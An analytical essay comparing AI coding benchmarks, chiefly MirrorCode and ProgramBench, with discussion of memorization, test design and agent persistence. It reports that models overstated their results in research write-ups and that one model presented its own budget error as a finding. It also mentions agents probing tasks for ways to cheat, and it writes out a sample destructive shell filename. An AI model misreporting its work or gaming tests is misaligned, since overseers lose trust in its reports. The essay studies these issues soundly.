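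Fable 5's drop in Ada is only 3 points, but it is measured from few runs. With three runs per program, each language has at most 45 runs, so 3 points is a difference of one or two runs. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, and Fable 5's real disadvantage in Ada could be 10 points or zero. The uncertainty is probably smaller because the model attempted the same programs in both languages, but the 3-point estimate is still imprecise.

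The Ada score is stronger evidence than the drop. Fable 5 solved 61% of its Ada runs, and it had almost certainly never seen the programs written in Ada, so it can't have copied the finished code from memory.

Copying was already difficult in Go for many of the targets. Pkl is written mainly in Java, ruff in Rust, and the CommonMark converter in C, so even a model that remembered every line would have to translate the code into Go. The comparison between Go and Ada therefore directly tests copying only for gotree and other programs with a public Go version. For the other programs, it mostly compares a translation into Go with a translation into Ada.

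GPT-5.5's much larger drop isn't good evidence of copying either. A model with little practice in Ada will make more mistakes in it, even on a program it has never seen, and one remaining mistake is enough to fail under the 100% rule. Differences in skill could also explain why the drop was smallest for the best model.

Epoch AI could separate the two explanations by comparing targets originally written in Go with the others. Suppose a model scored 20 points lower in Ada than in Go on programs originally written in Go, but only 5 points lower on the other programs. Weaker Ada skills would explain a drop of about 5 points in both groups, and the other 15 points would suggest that the model had benefited from remembering Go code. The comparison would need no new runs, but the 15 targets may include too few Go programs for a reliable answer.

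None of this tests whether models remember designs, because a model can carry a design from Go to Ada as easily as a person can. Models are also fairly good at moving whole programs between languages. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark of that skill, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with 70%, and Fable 5 scored 55%. So if Fable 5 remembered gotree's structure well, it could still have used that memory when writing in Ada.

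### What the private targets can add

The three private targets may not rule out memorization, because a secret task can still be based on a public program. Epoch AI describes MirrorCode's tasks in general as rebuilding open-source programs. If that includes the private ones, models may have been trained on their code too.

Good results on the private targets would therefore show that a model hadn't merely practised on the published tasks, but not that it could rebuild a program it had never seen.

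The leaderboard's two private programs are very few, even for detecting practice. A model that always solves 64% of programs of this kind and never solves the rest would solve both private programs 41% of the time and neither 13% of the time, depending only on which programs Epoch AI happened to choose. Running the model more times on each program wouldn't reduce this variation.

The private targets should become more useful as new models come out, because a single model's results can't show a trend. If several generations improved steadily on the public programs but not on the private ones, there would be reason to suspect that developers were training on the published tasks.

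### Testing a program that no model has seen

Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen code. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham similarly argued that success on a benchmark shows that a model can do similar tasks, unless it has trained on the test. Adamczewski replied that it is hard to say what counts as similar. Rebuilding an unpublished toolkit for evolutionary trees, given a manual and a runnable copy, would be about as similar to rebuilding gotree as a task can be. The model would already have the knowledge needed to write the toolkit's code, even though it had never seen that code.

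The expectation is probably right, at least for programs that do familiar things. The Ada results make copying an unlikely explanation for the best scores, and a model could still use its general knowledge on a program it hadn't seen. The main uncertainty is how much worse a model would do if it had to invent the design.

Testing models on several newly written programs would check this directly, since they could not have memorised the code or design. If models did about as well on these as on public programs of similar difficulty, memory of the originals would hardly matter. A large drop would mean that MirrorCode overstates what models can do for a company with private code.

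One new program wouldn't be enough, because a failure might only mean that it was harder than expected. With ten, the standard error of a 64% score would still be about 15 points, so the test could detect a large drop but not a modest one. Writing ten programs the size of gotree would also be expensive. An AI could write them cheaply, but a related model might guess the design easily because it would have made the same choices. Programs that companies have used internally for years and never published would be better, if the owners agreed.

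Changing the existing targets would take less work. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues, 2026) uses altered inputs to estimate how much better coding models do on material they have probably seen than on material they probably haven't. Epoch AI could do something similar by changing how gotree rounds branch lengths in its drawings, or what a few of its commands print, and updating the documentation and tests to match. A model that worked from the binary would follow the new behaviour, while one that relied on memory would tend to reproduce the old behaviour, at least until a test failed. But small changes would leave most of the design intact, so this method would be more reliable for detecting careless use of memory than for measuring how much memory helped.

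Epoch AI could also look for signs of memorization in runs it has already completed. The scaffold records each session in full, including every command the agent ran on the original program. If the finished program correctly handled an odd case that the agent had never tried and that appeared in neither the documentation nor the sample tests, the model may have remembered the original code. It could also have guessed, so one such case would prove little, but dozens in one program would be hard to explain without memorization.

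## ProgramBench: a similar test that no model passed at launch

About a month after MirrorCode's preliminary results, Yang and colleagues from Meta, Stanford and Harvard released ProgramBench, a much larger benchmark of the same kind. They asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs, each from a runnable copy and its documentation, and no model fully solved any of them. In April, Epoch AI had reported that one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, could rebuild almost every program in MirrorCode up to the size of gotree.

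No model passed ProgramBench at launch, but Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 18.5% of its programs by late October. Still, in the spring, one model did very well on MirrorCode and failed completely on ProgramBench, and the reason matters to anyone relying on either result.

### Two hundred programs, six hours each

The easiest programs include cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling text as in the film *The Matrix*. Everyday tools such as ripgrep, which searches files, are in the middle. The hardest include the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the 1.97-million-line interpreter for the web language PHP. The median program has only 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree.

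The agent works without internet access and can run the original program but not read its code, as in MirrorCode. Its simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, lets the model issue a shell command at each step and see the result. A run has no cost limit but ends after 1,000 steps or six hours, and the scaffold warns the model when fewer than 20 steps or ten minutes remain. The model may write the new program in any language but must include a script that builds it.

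### Tests written by an agent that could read the code

Yang and colleagues had an AI agent write new tests that run the whole program. They couldn't just reuse the projects' own tests, because 59 of the 200 projects had none and the others had mostly unit tests, which don't work on a rebuilt program.

Unlike the agents that later tried to rebuild the programs, this agent could read the source code. It wrote tests, ran them on the original and measured their line coverage, the share of the program's lines that ran at least once. Then it wrote more tests aimed at the lines that hadn't run. This produced a median of 750 tests per program, compared with an average of 28 when the researchers asked for a full set in one go. About a fifth of the final tests came from the projects' existing tests.

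Language models tend to write tests that are too easy to pass, such as ones that only check that a program finished without crashing. An automatic checker flagged these tests, and the agent rewrote them. To see whether this helped, the researchers ran the tests on a dummy program that did nothing useful. It passed 18.5% of the tests written without the checker and 3.7% of those written with it. The researchers then deleted the tests that the dummy program still passed, along with any that the original program didn't pass every time.

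The tests covered 79.7% of the lines of code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage was much lower for some of the largest programs, at 47% for FFmpeg and 13% for Doxygen, which generates documentation from code. A program could therefore pass every FFmpeg test and still lack much of FFmpeg's functionality.

A test can also run a line of code without checking that the result is correct. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a programmer's critique, points out that most of the tests for cmatrix cover the options a user can type. The few tests of the animation check only that something happened, so a version with a bad animation could score extremely high.

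Some of the other tests are loose too. One for the database DuckDB loads a table with two people, selects those with a value above 150, and checks that the output contains "Bob" and not "Alice". ProgramBench is easier than MirrorCode in this respect, because MirrorCode would require the whole output to match, including the spacing of the table.

### How the agents spent their effort

Yang and colleagues sorted every command from four of the models by purpose. Running or inspecting the original program, which they call probing, made up 22.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 34.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the commands. Writing code made up the largest share, 37.5% to 48.7%, and reading files made up 13% to 16%.

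The percentages are similar, but the models ran very different numbers of commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 per program, Opus 4.7 used 157, and GPT-5.4 used 17. GPT-5.4 therefore spent roughly a quarter to a third of its 17 commands, or four to six, on finding out what the original does. A single command can run a program several times, but this is still very little investigation of a program with hundreds of tests.

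Lead author John Yang gives a kinder description in an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). He says that GPT models study the program thoroughly at the start, write a specification and then produce the code in one go, while Claude models alternate between probing the program and writing code. That may be true of the newer GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.4's 17 commands seem too few for thorough study. In 39.5% of its runs, GPT-5.4 never changed a file after creating it.

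Most runs fell far short of passing every test. Opus 4.6 had the best average, passing 52% of the tests per program, and GPT-5.4 passed 38%. Even on the 28 programs that the researchers rated easy, Opus 4.6 averaged only 74%. Across all models, the median run passed 32% of its tests, and fewer than one run in 20 passed more than 90%. On MirrorCode, by contrast, failed runs typically pass at least 90% of their tests.

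The rebuilt programs were also short. Among those that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and the models usually used about three files instead of 15. Part of the difference in length is because the models wrote most often in Python, which needs fewer lines than C for the same job. Some of it is probably due to missing features.

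### The exchange on Hacker News

Adamczewski wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that ProgramBench's score of zero was "very different from what we find in MirrorCode". He suspected that the researchers' setup didn't bring out what the models could do, or that the tasks were unfair or impossible under the limits, or both. He was busy preparing the full release of MirrorCode and said he hoped to look into the difference afterwards.

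Another commenter thought the two results were perfectly consistent because ProgramBench was harder. In this commenter's view, MirrorCode consisted mostly of routine programs of moderate length, such as `cal`, which most second-year students could write. Only Pkl came anywhere near the complexity of SQLite or FFmpeg, and Opus 4.6 had failed on it.

Adamczewski replied that the commenter was confusing ProgramBench's hardest programs with its average ones. He said the models hadn't solved even the easiest ProgramBench programs, whereas Opus 4.6 had rebuilt almost every MirrorCode program up to gotree's size (around 15 to 20 programs). The preliminary runs on Pkl had stopped at 1 billion tokens, or about $550, and a larger budget might have been enough to rebuild it.

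He also doubted that `cal` was so routine. MirrorCode has 1,365 tests for it, and he offered to bet that an average computer science undergraduate, working full-time without AI, couldn't pass all of them in three days.

Adamczewski has the stronger argument about size. FFmpeg's difficulty can explain why no model rebuilt it, but not why no model rebuilt pingu, a 212-line program that adds a cartoon penguin to the results of a network test. His own two explanations remain, but he hadn't yet tested either.

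### Comparing the designs

The table sets ProgramBench at its launch beside MirrorCode. The August figures are the settings of the leaderboard that Epoch AI now maintains.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sample tests | none | about two thirds of the tests |
| Budget per run | 1,000 steps, any cost | 1 billion tokens for most programs in June; 10 billion in August |
| Time per run | 6 hours | no limit in June; 7 days in August |
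| Program size | median 8,635 lines; largest 1.97 million | from tiny utilities to roughly 100,000 lines |
| Source of tests | about 80% by an AI agent with the source code; the rest from the projects | the projects' own tests, real-world data and language models |
| What a test checks | sometimes only part of the output | all printed output, character by character |
| Pass rule | every test | every test |
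| Attempts | one per program | three per program and language in August |

MirrorCode and ProgramBench both officially require a program to pass every test, although Epoch AI counted gotree as rebuilt despite one failed test. A looser rule would hardly have raised scores on ProgramBench. At launch, the best model passed more than 95% of the tests on only six of the 200 programs (3%).

Bad luck can't explain the zero either. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* rightly criticises the single attempt per program, because results vary a lot. In its tests, a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, tried to rebuild Doxygen five times and scored between 0% and 34%. The attempt that scored 0% produced code that wouldn't compile. On bedtools2, a toolkit for genetic data, Opus 4.7's single attempt scored 2%, while four of DeepSeek's five attempts scored between 16% and 24%. One attempt is therefore a poor measure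 of how well a model can rebuild a particular program. But Opus 4.6 made 200 attempts in total. If its average chance of success had been as high as 1.5%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of solving nothing (0.985^200).

The kind of program probably matters somewhat. Many of ProgramBench's targets, such as file managers and typing games, fill the screen and respond to keys, which makes them harder for an agent to operate than a program that takes one line and prints text. The commenter on Hacker News stressed that ProgramBench had complex programs in C. Models did worse on programs written in C or C++, passing 28% of the tests on average, compared with 38% each for Go and Rust. However, they also failed on every Go and Rust program, and on all 31 text-processing tools, which are the closest to MirrorCode's targets.

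Letting models choose the programming language should, if anything, have made ProgramBench easier. When Yang and colleagues required models to use a different language from the original program, scores fell only modestly.

### Why agents stopped too early

 

The most important difference is probably MirrorCode's visible tests, since an agent can check at any time which of them it still fails. A ProgramBench agent gets some of the files that the tests use, such as images and recordings, but no tests, so it has to devise its own comparisons to judge its progress.

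The way the runs ended suggests that this made a big difference. In 98.1% of them, the agent chose to submit its program, although the typical program failed about two thirds of the tests. An agent that had just seen 500 failures would have had an obvious reason to keep working. Without that information, many agents apparently thought their programs were finished, or didn't try hard to check.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the same figure that the limits of six hours and 1,000 steps didn't affect the models' results much. That is mostly right, but less so for Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the disagreement. It ran out of time on 29 of the 200 programs, which were nearly all the timeouts in the study. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more time, as Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours for gotree. Opus 4.6 also failed the other 171 programs, where its runs ended before the time limit.

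GPT-5.4 stopped work on 90% of its programs within 25 steps, although the limit was 1,000. This supports Adamczewski's suspicion that the models were under-elicited, at least for the GPT models. A different scaffold or a firmer instruction to keep checking their work might have improved their results a lot.

Yang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.27) between the number of steps an agent took and the share of tests it passed, so the number of steps accounts for about 7% of the variation in that share. But agents may take more steps on harder programs, which would hide the benefit of the extra steps. To find out whether persistence helps, someone would have to run the same model on the same program with and without encouragement to continue.

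An experiment on the visible tests would be just as simple. Researchers could show ProgramBench's agents two thirds of the tests, or hide all of MirrorCode's, and change nothing else. The visible tests are the most plausible explanation for much of the gap, but this remains unproven until someone runs such an experiment.

### Were the tasks fair?

Yang and colleagues guess that an average ProgramBench task would take a person or team days, weeks or even months, though they didn't time anyone. They argue that every task is still possible, because a test only checks what the original program does, and the agent can run the original on the same input.

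That is true, but the agent has to think of the input first. A program with 20 on/off options has more than a million possible combinations. The agent that wrote the tests could see in the source code which combinations get special treatment, while the agent rebuilding the program has to guess. Yang and colleagues accept this as part of the challenge. In the interview with Snorkel AI, Yang says that ProgramBench tests curiosity as well as programming.

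The documentation doesn't always help much. A Hacker News commenter who downloaded the files for the FFmpeg task reported that the documentation was a short introduction pointing to the full version online, which the agent couldn't access. The agent could still get a long list of options from FFmpeg itself, but it had far less guidance than an ordinary user.

MirrorCode's developers dealt with this problem by hand-picking programs. For the preliminary results, they chose four that seemed feasible for a human engineer under similar constraints. Yang and colleagues rejected that approach because people disagree about which details matter, and because nobody could make such judgements for hundreds of programs. They did check all 200 of their programs for features that an agent could not discover, and found none. They also identified five programs where tiny rounding differences could make a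 test unfair, but found no tests that were unfair for this reason.

Later results show that most of the tasks were far from impossible. The first solution came about a week after the launch, when Lieret (2026), a ProgramBench co-author, announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. The task was cmatrix, whose tests the critique had called too weak two days earlier, so this first success wasn't very demanding.

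Models have since done much better. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 37 of the 200 programs (18.5%) by 26 October. It passed more than 95% of the tests on 141 programs (70.5%), compared with six for the best model at launch. For those 141, an agent can evidently discover nearly everything the tests require.

On the remaining 104 of these programs, Opus 5.5 passed over 95% of the tests but not all, and these results are harder to interpret. The model may have made small mistakes, or a few tests may require something that no reasonable agent would think to try. Clark expects models to reach a very high score by the end of 2027, but says faults in the benchmark may keep them below 100%. In the spring, Yang guessed that a model would solve 80% within 12 to 18 months.

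### ProgramBench Vetted

*ProgramBench Vetted* is an attempt to build fairer tasks of this kind. Despite the name, it comes from Vetto, not Meta, and contains 50 new tasks rather than corrected versions of the original 200.

Vetto says it audited Meta's tasks and found four kinds of problem: duplicated tests, poorly prepared environments, opportunities to cheat, and unfairness. Duplicates distort partial scores. If 100 of a program's 750 tests check the same help message, an agent gets 13% of the marks for copying one piece of text. Unfair tests could explain why no model solved any task, but duplicates can't, because a program that passes one duplicate passes them all.

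To avoid these problems, Vetto makes up to 15 separate attempts to write tests for each program, using five leading models, and then removes redundant tests. AI "judges" look for faults at each stage, AI "doctors" repair them, and other agents look for ways to cheat. People choose the programs, settle the cases that the agents can't, and make the final decision on each task.

These are sensible precautions, but Vetto has an interest in showing that its own method is better, and it also recommends such tasks for training models. A higher score on its 50 tasks wouldn't prove that Meta's were unfair, because the new programs might be easier. A better test would be to repair a sample of Meta's original tasks and run the same models on both versions. Vetto also kept ProgramBench's standard agent setup, so its results can't show whether the models failed in May because they stopped too soon.

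## Work without an exact specification

Agents on MirrorCode and ProgramBench have a finished program to imitate, but most software projects start without one. Suppose a dental clinic wants a program that texts patients about their appointments. Someone has to decide whether a patient with two appointments on the same day gets one message or two, and what to send when a mother and her son share a phone number. An agent rebuilding an existing reminder program would try both cases and copy the results, but an agent writing the clinic's first one would have to ask or guess.

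Programmers call a description of what a program must do a specification, and a runnable original is an unusually exact one.

A clinic that orders a program to send appointment reminders may not know exactly what it needs. After a month, the receptionist might notice that patients who were reminded a week ahead had forgotten by the day of the appointment. The program would then be wrong even though it did exactly what the clinic ordered. This can't happen on MirrorCode, where the original program's behavior is correct by definition.

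### What exactly specified work is worth

Burnham argued on Epoch AI's podcast that success on exactly specified work matters in itself, because people can expect a model that does well on MirrorCode to write other precisely specified software of similar complexity. He thought this would interest a manager deciding whether to fire all the company's programmers, or a researcher studying whether AI could speed up its own development. Either could ask how much of the work they are considering resembles MirrorCode's tasks.

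How much AI speeds up a team depends heavily on how much of the team's work is exactly specified. If such work takes up 20% of the team's time and AI reduces that time to zero, the team finishes its projects 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8). If it takes up 80%, the team is five times as fast. MirrorCode helps to show whether AI can do exactly specified work, but not how common such work is. The share could also grow, because writing exact specifications becomes more worthwhile when an AI can do the rest cheaply.

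Adamczewski was less comfortable, and said the phrase "benchmark-reality gap" resonated with him. His example was GPQA, a set of advanced science questions that a web search won't answer. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, he would have predicted far greater effects on the economy than he saw when models were getting about half of them right. He suspected that fitting long, real projects into a benchmark may be inherently difficult, and that better designs will keep running into the same problem.

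Burnham replied that people had expected too much from benchmarks. He passed on a comparison by Florian Brand, who contributed programs to MirrorCode. AI's ability to fix bugs and add small features hasn't eliminated software engineers, but they now spend much more time delegating and managing than writing code. AI's success on self-contained tasks in other professions might change those jobs in a similar way.

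The two positions are compatible. Burnham recommends reading scores narrowly, and in Adamczewski's experience people, himself included, find this hard to do. Epoch AI invites the broader reading by introducing MirrorCode with a question about the largest software project AI can complete on its own. The results show only how large a command-line program AI can rebuild when it can consult the original.

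### A written description instead of a program

Testing agents without the original program can show how much it matters. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a written specification and an empty folder. The team works at Meta and includes John Yang, the lead author of ProgramBench. Each of the 186 tasks comes from an open-source project, with a median of 7,360 lines of code. The agent has four hours and no internet access, and it solves the task only if its program passes every hidden test.

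Thirteen models solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks, averaged over four runs, and Claude Opus 5 solved the most. Three of them also have known scores from MirrorCode's August leaderboard.

| Model | E2E-SWE | MirrorCode, August |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | about 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | about 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | about 10% |

Fable 5 did about equally well on both, while the two OpenAI models did far better with a written specification. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent on MirrorCode must discover the requirements as well as implement them, and discovering them can be the harder part. This would fit the behaviour of GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, which typically ran only 17 commands per program on ProgramBench.

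But the two benchmarks differ in other ways. More than half of the E2E-SWE tasks use Python, which is far more common in public code than Ada. The median E2E-SWE task has 38 hidden tests, while MirrorCode's targets have hundreds or thousands. A model that makes occasional small mistakes could therefore do well on E2E-SWE and badly on MirrorCode, even if it discovered requirements equally well on both.

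E2E-SWE's agents also had an exact specification, which took a lot of work to produce. For each task, a software engineer and a language model first wrote the tests, then a specification covering everything the tests check. If a test depended on a choice the specification left open, they either added the choice to the specification or loosened the test. AI reviewers compared the tests with the specification, then studied failures from real attempts to find cases where the task was at fault. The median specification has almost 17,000 characters, or roughly 2,800 words.

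The effort seems to have worked. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 744 attempts by four models, including its own, and judged that faults in the tasks had changed the outcome of only 16 (2.2%). This isn't an independent check, but Ding and colleagues think Opus 5 may also have attributed some of the models' real mistakes to the tasks.

Ordinary descriptions of software work can be much less reliable. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 bug-fixing tasks and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI had chosen tasks that models kept failing, so the rate across all bug-fixing tasks is probably lower. But each task concerned a single problem in an existing program, and a description of a whole program has many more places for such faults.

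Ding and colleagues describe E2E-SWE as the second stage of a project. In the first stage, a person works with a language model to turn the project's goals into a specification. For the dental clinic, someone would decide about shared phone numbers at this stage. Neither E2E-SWE nor MirrorCode measures how well an AI would write the specification alone. When Ding and colleagues built their tasks, a language model drafted most of the text, while engineers looked for gaps and made the judgement calls.

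In E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues also looked for memorisation by counting how many of the 12-token sequences in each agent's code appeared in the original project. For Fable 5, the overlap exceeded 50% on 30 of the 186 tasks and reached 98% on one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it never exceeded 15%. Fable 5 can evidently reproduce some public projects almost word for word, which makes its lead on MirrorCode more suspect. However, it solved the high-overlap tasks no more often than the other tasks, and copying can't easily explain its score of 61% in Ada.

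### When the requirements change

Even a good specification goes out of date, because people ask for new features once they start using a program. *SlopCode Bench* tests how well AI agents handle such requests. Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison leads the project, with support from Snorkel AI and others. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in all. At each checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and has to extend the program it has already written.

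In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching code. At first the tool only has to find pieces of text in Python files. Later it must recognise patterns in the structure of the code, such as any function call with two inputs, and eventually make corrections automatically. An agent that treated each file as plain text at the start would pass the early tests easily, but it would then have to replace much of its program or build the new features awkwardly on top of the old.

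GPT-6 Astra has the best score under the strictest rule, which counts a checkpoint only if the program passed it and all earlier ones. It did so on 32 of the 196 checkpoints (16%). Without the requirement to pass earlier checkpoints, it passed 62 (32%), and it passed the core tests on 136 (69%). So the main functions usually worked, but something less central was often wrong.

The 16% doesn't prove that the agent's earlier code got in its way. Under the strictest rule, the score falls even if the code stays perfectly clean, because one failure disqualifies every later checkpoint of the same problem. With five checkpoints and an independent 32% chance of passing each, the expected score is:

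(0.32 + 0.32² + 0.32³ + 0.32⁴ + 0.32⁵) ÷ 5 ≈ 9%

Astra did better than that, probably because its successes were concentrated on the easier problems. To test whether bad code was holding the agent back, one could replace its program with a well-organised version halfway through a problem and see whether it passed more of the remaining checkpoints.

Snorkel AI also reports measures of the code itself. One of them, erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity is in complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function and goes up by one with each `if` or loop. Each function's weight is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

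For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a weight of 200. Ten functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, also have a combined weight of 200. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5, and splitting the long function into enough short ones would reduce the erosion to zero.

The leaderboard doesn't clearly show that programs with high erosion are harder to extend. GPT-6 Sol's run had the most erosion (0.79) but the second-best score under the strictest rule (15%), while the older GPT-5.4's run had the least erosion (0.28) and scored 9%. Newer models may be good enough to cope with messy code, at least over the five or six checkpoints of a typical problem. Real programs go through hundreds of changes, so the expected effect could still appear later.

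The verbosity measure is harder to use. It is defined as the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated, but for Astra's best run the leaderboard lists 16% for verbosity and 83% for wasteful lines alone. These figures can't both be right under the published definitions.

### What output tests leave out

MirrorCode's tests check what a program prints at one point in time. Snorkel AI objects to such snapshots because a program can be entirely correct and still make the next change much harder. For instance, an agent could rebuild gotree with a separate copy of the tree-reading code in each of its 40 commands and still pass every test. But if biologists later changed the file format slightly, someone would have to make the same correction 40 times, and any command they missed would misread its input.

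Security is a different problem because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. For example, a document converter might pass the file's name to the system's command line. This works for `report.txt`, but if someone sends a file called `a; rm -r ~`, a careless version may treat the second half of the name as a command and delete the user's files. The original program might have handled such names safely, but an agent that compared outputs only on files with ordinary names, however many it tried, would have no reason to notice.

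Tests can also miss a program that is far too slow. A tool for finding duplicate rows could compare every row of a table with every other row. At 100 million comparisons per second, a table of 1,000 rows would need about 500,000 comparisons and take 0.005 seconds. A table of a million rows would need about 500 billion comparisons and take 83 minutes. The tool would print the same answer as a well-designed one, so both would pass a test that uses a small table.

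Speed is the easiest of these to add to a benchmark, by running large inputs with a time limit. Tools that generate huge numbers of strange inputs can find some security faults. Maintainability has no such simple test, so someone has to try changing the program or at least read it.

Adding such requirements could make the tasks considerably harder. Adamczewski's impression was that the agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler introduced bugs when they tried to add optimisations. If a faster version breaks something that used to work, an agent may have to choose between speed and correctness, and MirrorCode scores only correctness.

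### A clear goal but no known answer

In research, the goal can be clear even when nobody knows what to build. David Owen, one of MirrorCode's authors, reports on a test of this kind, InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Models had to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had never seen.

By Owen's measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. If the usual training method scored 50 on some test and the human method scored 60, Sol's method would score 51.5 and Fable 5's 50.2. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, so they had a fair chance to try out their ideas. They also overstated their results in their write-ups.

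Exact feedback was therefore not enough. When a MirrorCode agent fails a test, it can see which output is wrong and what the right one is. A researcher whose training method scores 51.5 learns only that the method isn't very good, not what to change or whether a score of 60 is possible.

The two models also rank in the opposite order on MirrorCode. InnovationEval compares them on only one invention, so its result is weak evidence that Sol is the better researcher. But the reversal suggests that rebuilding programs and inventing methods are rather different skills.

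Two newer models did better, though neither fully matched the human method. Their training had already covered that method, so their results can't show that they would have invented it. This problem will keep recurring in tests of invention, because each new discovery soon enters models' training data. Epoch AI would need a supply of recent discoveries to keep the test going.

### Epoch AI's own work

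Epoch AI has also tested models on jobs where even the goal is partly a matter of opinion. The project grew out of Epoch researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own work. The models failed all of his tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

In a larger round in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

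Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of these requirements the model met, and explains that 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

In the November round, which Hong graded by hand, no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index.

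Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so an average of 82% doesn't mean AI is 82% of the way to doing the job. On a rubric with 20 items, 82% would leave three or four unmet, and someone would have to find and fix them. This is harder than fixing a program that passes 82% of its tests, because a failed test identifies the fault. With a research report, the reviewer may have to redo part of the analysis to discover that it was wrong.

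No model met the standard on any task, but this is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because Epoch AI removes tasks from the list once AI can do them reliably. By October it had removed a basic chart-making task, which Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first attempt, and had partly automated that step in its daily work. Epoch AI's staff are also judging work that might replace their own, by a standard they set themselves. Hand grading is probably unavoidable for such tasks, but another organisation might have accepted some of the results.

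### Failures of judgement

In the October round, the best models did relatively well on coding and data analysis but worse on tasks that required judgement. For one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. The code worked as intended, so an output test might well have passed. Astra's mistake was not checking whether the failures had a more mundane explanation.

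Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake when it had to design a chart. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it crammed in so much information that readers would have struggled to see the point, even if every number was correct. An Epoch AI designer with the same task produced a simple, clean chart.

The November models had similar weaknesses in the research tasks. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which weakens an obvious remedy for a bad first attempt, having the model review and improve it. On MirrorCode, the agent can compare its program's output with the original's, so a preference for its own work can't hide a difference between them.

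In a more encouraging result, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would, though still below the standard for employees. The task shares a lot with exactly specified work, because a data centre has a definite size and power supply, and evidence can show that an estimate is wrong.

### Can agents learn any system by using it?

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, draws a much bigger conclusion from how agents on MirrorCode "self-orient" in an unfamiliar program. He suggests that very capable agents may be able to reproduce whatever they interact with, and even "bootstrap their own form of industrial civilization" by observing ours from outside. He isn't a neutral reader of the results, because Anthropic sells the models that did best on the benchmark.

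Agents can clearly work out how unfamiliar programs behave, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on most of ProgramBench without any sample tests. This is much weaker evidence that they could do the same in industry. A command-line program returns its output in a fraction of a second, gives the same output every time, and isn't damaged if the agent tries something foolish. An agent studying a steelworks would have to wait hours or days for a result, pay for the materials, and allow for differences between batches of ore. It couldn't run the thousands of experiments that make a MirrorCode task manageable.

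Knowing what something does is also different from knowing how to make it. An agent on MirrorCode only has to learn what the program does, because it already knows how to program and any code that prints the right text is enough. Testing a steel beam can show how much weight it bears, but not the furnace temperature or how to build the furnace.

Epoch AI's graphic design task is a small test of Clark's idea in office work. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the house style but still got it wrong. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples as one of the things models did less well. Unlike an agent with a reference binary, Fable 5.1 couldn't submit a draft and see exactly how it differed from what an Epoch AI designer would have made.

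The evidence fits a narrower version of Clark's claim, which is that agents can learn the rules of a system if they can experiment on it freely and compare exact results. Many commercial programs and online services come close to meeting those conditions. Keeping source code secret may therefore protect a company less than it used to if customers can use the program as much as they like.
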